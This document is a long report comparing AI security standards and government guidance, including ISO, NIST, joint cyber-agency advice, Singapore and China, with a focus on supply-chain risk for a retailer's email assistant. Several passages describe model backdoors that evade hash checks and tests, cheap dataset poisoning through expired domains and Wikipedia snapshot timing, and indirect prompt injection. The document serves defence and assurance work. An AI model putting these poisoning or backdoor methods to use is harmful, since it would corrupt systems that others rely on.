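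ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for organizations that certify AI management systems, adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of all management systems. According to AI Era, the added rules cover the competence of auditors, the calculation of audit time and the contents of certification documents. Competence matters because an auditor who knows nothing about machine learning could confirm that the retailer has a procedure for checking training data without noticing that the procedure would never catch a poisoned record. Rules on audit time make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering shorter audits.

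Because accreditation is voluntary, a certifier can sell 42001 certificates even if no one has checked its work against 42006. ISO says an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily bad. Buyers can look up accredited certificates in CertSearch, an international database.

### What a certificate shows about a model

The retailer could hold both certificates even if the open-weight model behind its assistant contained a backdoor. Its supplier procedure might require staff to read a model's documentation, compare the file with the published hash, run a set of tests and get a manager's approval. Staff could follow every step correctly and still miss the backdoor. The hash would match if the backdoor was there before the developer published the file, and the tests would not reveal it if they did not include the secret trigger. An auditor who sampled the records would find them in order and correctly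 recommend the certificate.

The auditor was examining the retailer's management system. ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications" (ISO, 2023). The IAF, until recently the international accreditation body, distinguishes this kind of certification from product certification, which checks the product itself against a specification. A buyer worried about a particular model needs something closer to a product check, though even that can miss a backdoor.

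The timing of audits adds to the problem. If the auditor visits in March and the retailer switches to a different model in May, the certificate stays valid, and the next surveillance visit is ten months away. The retailer's own procedures should catch a bad replacement, but no outsider will have checked the new model before that visit.

Scope can mislead a buyer more directly. The company that connects the assistant to the mailbox might advertise a 42001 certificate that covers only the AI it uses to screen job applicants. The retailer should ask for the certificate's scope and for the statement of applicability, which would show whether the supplier had excluded the controls on data provenance or on its own suppliers. The supplier may refuse to share the statement, because an organisation must make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

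A certificate is still useful evidence about a supplier's practices. It indicates that the company has assigned responsibility for AI, assessed its risks and let an outsider inspect its records. If someone discovers a backdoor in a popular model, a supplier with a working management system should be able to find out quickly whether it uses that model and who must replace it. A student who publishes a model on a hub probably has no such system, though the student's model may well be safer than the supplier's.

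### The price of the texts

The ETSI baseline and NIST's guidance are free to download, but ISO sells its standards. ISO/IEC 42001 costs 225 Swiss francs for 51 pages. ISO's *AI and information security management package* combines it with 27001 for 342 francs, down from 380. Even the 46-page 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 27090 sold for 76.70 euros in Germany, according to DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025-04* (2025), and the final draft started at 233.60 euros, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026). ISO/IEC 27090 also draws on other standards, including 42001, which a reader may have to buy separately.

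These sums are small for a company already paying for a certification audit, but they matter more to a student with an open-weight model or a ten-person company that wants to know whether a standard is relevant. The free sample of ISO/IEC 42001 ends before Annex A, so readers can see that the controls exist but not what they require.

Copyright is a further obstacle. ISO does not allow a buyer to post a standard on an intranet without written permission, so the retailer cannot freely share its copy with all its staff or a tool supplier. Outsiders who want to check a company's claim that its product "aligns with" 27090 have to buy the text. Copyright also makes it harder to compare the standards in public, because an author can reproduce ETSI's provisions in full but only summarise ISO's.

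OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a free 383-page guide from a non-profit software-security community, covers many of the same attacks and defences as 27090, and its editors say that it shaped the ISO document. A small firm could learn much of the subject from the guide, but not which of its recommendations ISO had adopted.

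## What does NIST guidance ask for?

NIST has spread its AI guidance across many documents. The slides for the *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) list eight AI and cybersecurity projects for a one-hour panel. Four documents matter most to a firm that buys or adapts AI.

| Document | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) | Managing all the risks of AI, including unfairness and accidents | Version 1.0, January 2023; NIST was revising it in December 2025 |
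| SP 800-218A | Developing generative AI and other large models securely | Final, July 2024 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Deciding which security outcomes to work on first | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Adapting individual security controls to AI | Partial outline, January 2026 |

The AI RMF is the broadest of the four documents. For attacks on AI systems, it refers readers to NIST's general security frameworks, and the other three documents adapt such frameworks to AI. The Cyber AI Profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that any organisation might aim for. The overlays build on SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand specific controls. SP 800-218A builds on NIST's guide to writing secure software. All four are voluntary for private companies, though federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53 to their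 own systems.

### The two finished documents

The AI RMF groups its outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each outcome describes a state that an organisation should reach, but not how to reach it. Six outcomes deal specifically with third parties, two each under Govern, Map and Manage.

Govern 6.1 calls for policies on third-party risks, including the risk of infringing someone else's intellectual property. Govern 6.2 calls for a contingency plan in case high-risk third-party data or AI systems fail. The retailer would plan how staff will answer customers if the tool connecting its assistant to the mailbox breaks down. To follow Map 4.1 and 4.2, the retailer would identify the technical and legal risks of each component and document its controls for them.

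Under Manage 3.1, the retailer keeps monitoring third-party components after adopting them, and 3.2 applies this to pre-trained models in particular. If researchers find a backdoor in the open-weight model a year after launch, a retailer that follows 3.2 has a good chance of hearing about it. But none of the six outcomes specifies a particular attack or test, so two firms could meet them with very different amounts of work.

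NIST has been revising the AI RMF because the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these topics appear in the framework's third-party outcomes.

SP 800-218A is more specific. NIST wrote it for companies that produce models, companies that build systems on them, and buyers of those systems. It recommends that they verify the integrity and origin of any model or dataset they acquire, and scan and test it for malicious content before use. DSIT dropped a similar suggestion from its 2024 draft, so NIST's guidance goes further than the ETSI baseline here, though only as a recommendation.

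NIST also recommends analysing data for signs of poisoning before using it for training or fine-tuning. It suggests methods such as anomaly detection and filtering, which the retailer could apply to its customer emails. ETSI requires a check but does not explain how to do one. SP 800-218A covers development but not the operation of a finished system.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for SP 800-218A. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but NIST has kept the document and is drawing on it for the control overlays.

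### How the Cyber AI Profile works

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 has 106 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through all 106 and add considerations about AI where they see a need. They assume the reader already has a cybersecurity programme.

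NIST's Cyber AI Profile divides the subject into three focus areas. Secure covers protecting AI systems, Defend covers using AI in cyber defence, and Thwart covers resisting attackers who use AI. The retailer's assistant and its suppliers fall under Secure. Using AI to sort the retailer's security alerts would fall under Defend, and training its staff to recognise convincing phishing emails written with AI would fall under Thwart.

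Each outcome has a separate priority in each focus area. Priority 1 (high) is for outcomes to address first with the resources available, and priority 2 (moderate) is for those to address next. Priority 3 is "foundational", which Megas and colleagues say does not mean low; every outcome should receive some consideration. For example, making supply-chain risk part of wider risk management has priority 1 under Secure, 2 under Defend and 3 under Thwart.

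Megas and colleagues call the ranking "a subjective exercise" based on expert judgement and observations in the field, and they expect organisations to adjust it. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy points out that the Profile gives no specific instructions for achieving the outcomes. It lists other publications that might.

The Cybersecurity Framework has ten outcomes on supply-chain risk. The table lists each outcome's priority under Secure and the main advice about AI, taken from the Secure column or the general notes beside it.

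| Outcome | Priority | Advice specific to AI |
|---|---|---|
| GV.SC-01: set up a supply-chain risk programme | 2 | Give the origin of data as much weight as that of software and hardware |
| GV.SC-02: agree security roles with suppliers, customers and partners | 3 | Use an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components and their origins |
| GV.SC-03: make supply-chain risk part of wider risk management | 1 | Treat data as seriously as software |
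| GV.SC-04: know the suppliers and rank them by importance | 2 | None |
| GV.SC-05: put security requirements into contracts | 2 | Cover data as well as software and hardware |
| GV.SC-06: do due diligence before a formal relationship | 2 | Examine the supplier's data, training and evaluation methods |
| GV.SC-07: assess and monitor supplier risks throughout the relationship | 1 | None |
| GV.SC-08: include suppliers in incident planning | 2 | None |
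| GV.SC-09: monitor supply-chain practices over a product's life | 3 | None |
| GV.SC-10: plan for the end of the relationship | 3 | Check the terms of service on who owns the data and how others may use it |

An outcome can have high priority without requiring a new method for AI. GV.SC-07 has priority 1, but Megas and colleagues write that standard cybersecurity practices apply to it, as they do for seven of the ten outcomes under Secure. This puts them closer to the researchers who want to apply existing security methods to AI than to Cesarano and Monperrus, who doubt that those methods transfer.

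In their advice on GV.SC-01, Megas and colleagues also define the supply chain more broadly, to include all the data that goes into a model in training and in use. By that definition, every customer email the assistant reads is part of the retailer's supply chain, and an indirect prompt injection is a supply-chain attack. The retailer cannot vet each customer as it would a software vendor, so it would have to rely on limiting what the assistant can do after reading a message.

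### Three outcomes in practice

Under GV.SC-06, an organisation should do due diligence before entering a formal relationship with a supplier. For AI, Megas and colleagues add that suppliers should do their own due diligence, and that their training methods and input data should be accessible and transparent. The retailer can raise these points with a commercial model developer, but the developer may refuse to describe its data. Like ISO's supplier controls, GV.SC-06 hardly applies to a student's model from a hub. ETSI's rules on poorly documented components cover that case more directly.

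In the same row, Megas and colleagues recommend adversarial testing of third-party AI before adoption, but only under Defend. The retailer would therefore find this advice for the tool that sorts security alerts but not for the assistant that reads its customers' mail. Nothing about the two systems explains the difference, which may only reflect an early draft.

ID.AM-07, which has priority 1 under Secure, calls for an inventory of data and metadata (details that describe the data). In ordinary security work, the retailer might record that it has a database of customer emails, where it keeps them and who may read them. For AI, Megas and colleagues recommend that it also record the data's origin, any conditions on its use, and the changes that software makes to the data in memory during training. If the retailer's software removes names and shortens long emails before fine-tuning, the inventory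 should include both steps. An unexplained change could then be a sign that someone had poisoned the data. The Profile is broader here than ETSI's provisions on recording sources, which cover only public training data.

ID.RA-09 calls for an organisation to assess whether hardware and software are authentic and intact before acquiring and using them. It has priority 2 under Secure. Megas and colleagues write that the methods do not change for AI but matter more, because buyers can see little of what is inside third-party tools. Checking a file against its published hash works the same way for a model as for ordinary software, although it reveals less about the model.

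Each row also lists related controls in SP 800-53, which link the outcome to specific safeguards. For ID.RA-09, the list includes SR-11, which covers component authenticity. The overlays are the next place to look for how SR-11 applies to a model, but NIST has only proposed including that control and has not drafted guidance on it.

### What the workshop wanted changed

Megas and colleagues published the draft Profile on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. On 14 January, NIST held a workshop on it. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) published the official account, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (IR 8607), on 3 August. According to NIST, the main themes included governance, AI attack surfaces, the need for a consistent vocabulary and the stability of the Profile over time.

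Participants supported the project and criticised the draft mostly for what it lacked. NIST reports that they wanted more examples of AI agents, which may need special treatment in all three focus areas. They also asked for use cases and more practical resources, especially to help small organisations. But they did not want guidelines so specific that new technology would soon make them obsolete. NIST could satisfy both requests by keeping the Profile general and putting the detail in the overlays, but small organisations would then have to wait for the overlays.

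The format was another problem. The draft is mainly about 70 pages of tables, and participants suggested a filterable workbook and a machine-readable version. They also proposed cryptographic signing, certification and AI bills of materials for supply chains. They did not settle who should be accountable for the security of an AI system.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments at the workshop and during the consultation, and then arranged three online working sessions. The first, on 28 April, dealt with how to clarify the priorities and considerations, according to NIST's (2026) invitation.

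The next version of the Profile is to be an "Initial Public Draft", but it does not seem to have appeared. NIST's catalogue entry for the Profile lists only the December 2025 text. In August, the entry for *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), which covers an earlier workshop, still listed the Profile as a draft. Megas and colleagues warn that they may make significant changes before the final version, so a firm that bases its supplier checks on the current priorities may have to redo some of them.

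### What an overlay does to one control

A control in SP 800-53 has a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains it. An overlay adapts controls to one kind of system. It can change the requirement, suggest values for the blanks, expand the discussion or add controls the organisation would not otherwise have chosen.

NIST (2026) showed how this would work in an outline for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machinery will fail and one that screens job applicants. The retailer's demand-forecasting tool is also predictive AI.

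Control RA-05 requires an organisation to scan its systems for vulnerabilities but leaves the frequency blank. In the outline, NIST keeps the requirement's wording and fills in the blank by specifying scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline (the software that prepares data and trains the model), and at intervals that the organisation sets from its own risk assessment. The expanded discussion advises organisations to adapt their scanning to machine-learning frameworks, frequently updated libraries and model files.

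The retailer should therefore run a new scan when it replaces the forecasting model, even if the next routine scan is weeks away. But if it retrains the model on new sales figures every month, it has to decide whether that counts as a significant change, because NIST does not define the term. For the third occasion, the retailer again chooses the interval.

NIST does not alter the wording of a requirement in any of the 11 worked examples. It fills in a blank in one, RA-05, and changes only the discussion in the other ten. The discussion of AC-06, on least privilege (giving people and programs only the access they need), now covers services and AI agents as well as people. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline a separate identity and limiting which datasets an account can reach.

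The overlay would still add to the retailer's work. Six of its 11 controls are outside the "moderate" baseline, a standard set of more than 200 SP 800-53 controls that NIST assumes the organisation already has in place. One of the six, SC-07(10), aims to prevent data from leaving a system. Its new discussion includes tests for whether an attacker could extract training data through the model.

The assumption about the moderate baseline suits a federal agency, but a ten-person retailer would have a lot of work to do before it could start on the overlay. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives.

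For three controls on development and testing, NIST also assumes that the methods are consistent whether an organisation developed its AI system or bought it from a vendor. A retailer that buys a finished forecasting model has little way to confirm this. The controls most relevant to such a retailer, SR-04 on provenance and SR-11 on authenticity, are among 48 that NIST proposes to include but has not yet adapted.

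Each worked example also lists the relevant attacks from NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

### What NIST planned and what it had published

In the outline, NIST planned five volumes. It aimed to issue drafts of the first two by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June 2026) and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

| Volume | Subject | Planned draft | Published by early December 2026 |
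|---|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | By 30 June 2026 | Outline only |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | By 30 June 2026 | Outline with 11 worked controls |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | 2026 or 2027 | Concept paper only |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | 2026 or 2027 | Concept paper only |
| IR 8605D | Using AI agents, singly or together | 2026 or 2027 | Concept paper only |

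The page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project contained only the outline and a concept paper from August 2025, so the first two drafts were at least five months late.

NIST's first release covers the one type of AI that the retailer's assistant does not use. The assistant generates text, so it would need IR 8605B. It also uses tools to read mail and query a database, so IR 8605D would probably apply too, and fine-tuning might make IR 8605C relevant.

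### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is mainly about defending government systems and critical infrastructure, and about the most capable new models. It does not make any of NIST's guidance compulsory or mention the AI RMF, the Profile or the overlays.

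The order directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. They must consult several officials, including NIST's director. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies the measurement process as the part most relevant to the standards community.

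Another measure in the order may have more practical effect on AI supply chains. The order requires the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to find and confirm software vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. This could help with flaws in the libraries an AI system depends on, but not with backdoors in a model's weights.

### From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"

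A second order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the change covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, but not laws.

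On 20 October, NIST renamed its overlays project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). The project page lists the planned volume on predictive AI as "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI". NIST did not alter documents already issued, so the AI RMF, SP 800-218A and the draft Profile still use "AI". In December, Giella found both terms on several departments' websites.

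The order renames artificial intelligence without changing which systems the term covers. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already calls artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". The AI RMF's definition, which NIST adapted from the OECD's 2019 recommendation and the ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary standard, is very similar, but it leaves out "human-defined" and adds that systems vary in how autonomously they operate. These differences predate the order. The President also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

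US federal guidance is therefore still as close to the international definitions in substance, but it no longer uses the same term. ETSI and ISO call the retailer's demand-forecasting tool an AI system, while NIST will call it an SI system in new documents. The new term has another meaning in the AI industry, where "superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Anyone who links the requirements of a new federal document to those of an international standard has to read "SI" as "AI", not as a category of unusually powerful systems.

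## What do other governments ask for?

Cyber agencies in several countries now publish joint advice on AI, and two of their documents since 2025 deal with the supply chain. Singapore and China also have their own frameworks. Singapore's has a similar structure to the ETSI baseline. China's main standard is stricter than ETSI on some points, including data suppliers, but it is mostly about controlling the content a model produces.

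### Joint advice from cyber agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote *AI Data Security* (May 2025) with CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The document is non-binding advice, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies say an organisation that takes a foundation model (a large general model that others build on) from someone else should get assurances about the data behind it. They also say buyers should "strongly consider" requiring a formal certification that a model or dataset is free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this, because a supplier that had never checked its data could sign truthfully. If the retailer's supplier gives no assurances, the agencies advise only caution, whereas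 ETSI requires a written justification.

The agencies also show that attackers can poison a dataset cheaply by buying expired domains it links to. Buying enough of them often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset, COYO-700M, it cost about $60. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. It publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot and leave editors no time to correct it. The agencies cite an analysis that found up to 6.5% of Wikipedia could be open to this.

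The agencies advise curators of lists of web addresses to publish a hash of every item, and users to discard any download that doesn't match. Data crawled directly from the web has no original version to compare with. The agencies say organisations that lack the resources to check such data should avoid it for now. The retailer could easily follow this advice in its own fine-tuning and still depend on crawled data, because developers train nearly all large language models on it.

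The agencies recommend monitoring a system's inputs and outputs after deployment. Slow changes probably mean data drift, where the inputs gradually diverge from the training data, while abrupt changes more likely mean an attack. This rule is rough at best, because the agencies' own examples of drift include a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which would be abrupt, and a patient attacker could poison data slowly.

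The Australian-led guidance covers more of the supply chain, from data and models to hardware and hosted services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it on 16 October 2025. In March 2026, seven other agencies put their names to an expanded version:

- the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security
- Singapore's Cyber Security Agency
- South Korea's National Intelligence Service
- Japan's National Cybersecurity Office
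- New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre
- the UK's National Cyber Security Centre
- the US National Security Agency

CISA and the FBI signed the data guidance but not this document. The signatures of Japanese and South Korean agencies make it an official security text for those countries. Agencies from both countries and Singapore also signed the 2023 guidelines from the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA. No Chinese agency is among the signatories listed in the Chinese-language edition, the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024).

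The expanded text, which New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also distributes as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, is voluntary guidance for organisations that develop or deploy AI, including those that outsource everything except the training data. It advises them to require an AI bill of materials or an equivalent, and to keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. The retailer should test any update from its model's supplier before adding it to the registry. Its contracts with vendors could restrict the use of its data for training and give it the right to audit the vendors.

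The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) adds a section on quarantine. It advises organisations to hold outside data on an isolated system and scan it for malicious content and signs of poisoning before moving it to internal systems. The UK's cyber agency has signed this advice, which is more specific than what DSIT kept in the UK Code.

Some of the technical advice is optimistic. The agencies suggest that users build a model from its published components and verify the result with a checksum. This may work for packaging finished weights, but not for repeating the training, which gives different weights each time. The agencies also recommend fine-tuning and pruning (removing parts of a model) to disrupt hidden modifications, but they expect these to stop only some attacks. This fits NIST's evidence that backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

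The agencies recommend periodic performance tests and monitoring of inputs and outputs once a system is running. They warn that an organisation must also protect the reference data it uses for comparison, because an attacker who tampers with both the model and that data could make the results look normal.

### Singapore's guidelines and the addendum on agents

In 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*, two voluntary documents for "system owners". The Guidelines set out principles, and the Companion Guide collects practical measures from industry and academia. The agency says the Companion Guide is not prescriptive and plans to keep updating both documents.

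The OECD lists five stages in Singapore's Guidelines: planning and design, development, deployment, operations and maintenance, and end of life. ETSI's five phases are almost identical. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's summary, *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*, owners should assess security risks during planning. During development, they should secure the supply chain and development environment and protect AI assets. Sotiropoulos lists both Singapore documents among the references in the UK's implementation guide, so a firm that follows the UK guide may already be using some of Singapore's advice.

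Singapore's text mainly addresses the system owner, so the job of checking a downloaded model falls to the retailer. ETSI divides duties among three roles, and the student who uploaded the model would have duties as a Developer.

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore released an addendum, *Securing Agentic AI*, on 17 June 2026, after a consultation from October to December 2025. It adds a method for assessing risk according to what an agent can do. The agent's owner maps its workflow and looks for points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. For the retailer's assistant, the map would run from incoming email to the order database, which would expose the danger of indirect prompt injection. The addendum also contains controls for each stage of development, with examples such as coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. Singapore is ahead of NIST here, which has so far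 published only a concept paper for its own overlay on agents.

### China's framework and national standard

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The framework is guidance, and its practical effect will come largely through later standards. It sorts risks into three categories, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, application risks come from its use, and derivative risks are wider effects on society, such as job losses and energy demand. The framework also grades risks on five levels according to the setting, the system's intelligence and the scale of use.

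China's guidance covers more than attacks. The newsletter Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists open-source and supply-chain security among the measures, along with ethical reviews, kill switches and ways to trace AI-generated content. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has an "unwavering focus" on "information content risks". *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, lists protection against threats to national security and the public interest among the guideline's aims.

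China's specific requirements are in GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). GB/T marks a recommended national standard, but this one supports the filing and registration of AI services, and oversight departments can refer to it, so a provider that ignored it would be taking a risk. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubt that China can enforce the strictest measures while its AI companies compete so intensely.

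The standard is for organisations and individuals that offer generative AI to the public, especially where a service could shape public opinion. The retailer's assistant would probably fall outside its scope because it serves only staff, though a version for shoppers in mainland China would probably be covered.

Some of the rules on outside data are stricter than ETSI's. A provider that buys training data must have a contract, and it may not use the data if the seller cannot give commitments and supporting evidence on the data's source, quality and safety. For data the provider collects itself, the suggested assessment is to check at least 1,000 items for records such as source and time of collection. ETSI only recommends recording those details.

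Providers must regularly inspect models for backdoors and audit the security of the development framework and code. They must deal with any backdoor they find, for example by fine-tuning. They must also tell users, at least in summary, which models and algorithms a service uses. An earlier version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* of February 2024, included a supply-chain assessment of the hardware and software underlying a model. The requirements of the 2025 standard have no separate clause on such an assessment.

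After deployment, providers must continuously monitor inputs for injection attacks and data theft, and reassess a model after important updates. But they must also cut off users who enter "illegal or unhealthy information" a set number of times.

The rules on content are much more detailed than those on attacks. An appendix lists 31 risks, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Others include discrimination, copyright infringement and inaccurate answers, but none is an attack on an AI system. Providers sample each data source before collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample contains material from any of 29 of the 31 categories. A poisoned page about shoes would pass, because providers are checking for prohibited subjects.

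At least 90% of a model's sampled output must be free of all 31 risks. The suggested test has at least 2,000 questions, which the provider updates monthly. At least 500 more test whether the model answers questions it should not refuse, including some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declined every political question would do badly.

A provider that needs foreign training data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. Foreign data includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The rule sets no ratio, and a provider that uses no foreign data passes automatically.

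### Where the texts agree

All these governments expect some form of risk assessment. The NSA and its partners recommend repeating it throughout a system's life, Singapore places it in the planning stage, and TC260 grades risks by level.

They also agree on keeping records, though less closely. The Australian-led guidance recommends a bill of materials and a model registry, while the NSA's guidance recommends a signed database that logs every change to the data. The Chinese standard requires records of data collection. Singapore advises protecting AI assets, which is hard to do without a list of them.

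Both joint documents and the Chinese standard include checks before use, but for different purposes. The quarantine in the Australian-led guidance is meant to catch malware and poisoned data, while the Chinese sampling rule mostly catches material on forbidden subjects.

### Two meanings of "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". GB/T 45654 uses "security" in its English title, but CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because they judged the standard to be mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage.

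Suppose the retailer's assistant for Chinese shoppers gives an answer that officials think harms the national image. Under the Chinese standard, that answer contains a listed risk. An assessor using the ETSI baseline would have no security failure to report, because nobody has attacked the assistant, it is running the weights the retailer approved, and no data has leaked.

Western security texts also touch on politics and national origin. In its section on statistical bias, the NSA's guidance cites a US executive order that requires government AI to be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Australian-led guidance advises organisations to consider who owns a supplier and whether their own data may end up in a foreign location. These are brief remarks in documents about attacks, and ownership can affect the risk of an attack.

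Many differences between the frameworks are only in wording or strictness. ETSI recommends that developers record when they collected a web page, and Chinese assessors may check for the same record. Either rule helps to trace a poisoned page, so a committee could agree on a single wording that engineers in both places could apply in the same way.

A joint standard would not work for political content. If it banned output that harms "the national interest", Chinese and American assessors would fail different models under the same wording. A rule on foreign data has the same problem, because a dataset from Ohio is domestic in the United States and foreign in China. Clearer drafting would not resolve the conflict, because the governments would have to agree on whose interests a model should protect, and a standards committee cannot settle that for them.

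Many countries also restrict discrimination, privacy violations and copyright infringement, but usually in laws separate from their security standards. Moving those rules out of the Chinese security standard would bring it closer to the others, though they would still differ on subversion, separatism and national image.

### The frameworks side by side

| Framework | Legal force | Addressees | Third-party models and data | After deployment |
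|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, NSA and five other agencies, May 2025 | Voluntary | Mainly organisations that use AI | Verify data; seek assurances and certification from suppliers | Monitor inputs and outputs; watch for drift |
| Supply-chain guidance, Australia and seven other agencies, March 2026 | Voluntary | Organisations that develop or deploy AI | Quarantine data; require a bill of materials; test each model version | Monitor inputs and outputs; repeat performance tests |
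| Singapore's Guidelines and Companion Guide, October 2024, with the June 2026 addendum | Voluntary | System owners | Secure the supply chain; map where an attacker could exploit an agent | A separate stage for operations and maintenance |
| China's Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance that shapes later standards | Those who develop and apply AI | Open-source and supply-chain security measures | Safety guidelines for each stage of the life cycle |
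| China's GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025 | Recommended standard that supports filing and registration | Providers of generative AI to the public | Reject bought data without supplier commitments; inspect models for backdoors; balance foreign and domestic data | Monitor inputs for attacks and prohibited content; reassess after major updates |

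## How closely do the requirements match?

To find out how much of a second framework it already meets, a firm usually uses a crosswalk, a table that links the two frameworks' requirements. Many crosswalks show only that two requirements are related. In a stricter comparison of nine ETSI provisions with two ISO standards and two NIST documents, every provision has a related text, but only two are fully covered.

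### How to make a crosswalk

In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for experts who want to link other documents to NIST's own. They complain that many existing mappings don't explain how two requirements are related, so the reader still has to study both documents to learn whether one requirement can replace the other.

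The mapper first records who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of statement it compares, in which direction, and how exhaustive it needs to be. The online retailer with the customer-service assistant might want to know which ETSI provisions its NIST work already satisfies. Someone who only wants further reading would accept much looser links.

The mapper then chooses a style of relationship. NIST reserves the name "concept crosswalk" for the loosest style, which records that a link exists and nothing else. A stricter style borrows from set theory and treats each requirement as a set of duties. Two requirements can then relate in four ways:

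- **Equal:** they contain the same duties, even if the words differ.
- **Contains:** one includes everything in the other, and more. (NIST counts this as two relationships, one for each direction.)
- **Overlap:** they share some duties, but each has something the other lacks.
- **Unrelated:** they share no duties.

Finally, the mapper goes through the pairs and records a reason for each result. The result depends on whether the mapper compares the wording, the meaning or the effect of carrying out the requirement. Scarfone and colleagues give an example from two NIST frameworks. One calls for managing the credentials of "devices, users and processes", and the other calls for managing those of "individuals, processes, and devices". The two overlap in wording. They are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" are the same people, but if users are only some of the individuals, the second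 contains the first.

Two experts can therefore publish different results for the same pair without either making a mistake. Scarfone and colleagues recommend asking other experts to review a sample early, which reduces the effect of one person's bias. They also suggest checking pairs in both directions, which sometimes reveals links the mapper missed.

### Coverage depends on direction

Coverage between two frameworks can differ by direction, so a consultant could truthfully quote two different figures for the same pair. Suppose framework A has 10 requirements, and a firm that follows framework B fully meets 6 of them. B then covers 60% of A. If B has 40 requirements and a firm that follows A fully meets 4 of them, A covers 10% of B.

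Partial matches can inflate the figure. Suppose B also partly covers each of A's other four requirements. A crosswalk that counts any link would then show all 10 as "mapped", although a firm that follows B can be sure of meeting only 6.

Combining crosswalks is also risky, because two requirements that each overlap with a third may not overlap with each other. For example, an ETSI provision on telling users about updates may overlap with an ISO control on information for users, which may overlap with a NIST outcome on training, yet the ETSI provision and the NIST outcome may have nothing in common. A firm that joins an ETSI-to-ISO table to an ISO-to-NIST table can end up relying on links that nobody has checked. This problem doesn't arise where each requirement contains the next, because the first then contains the last.

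### Nine provisions and four other texts

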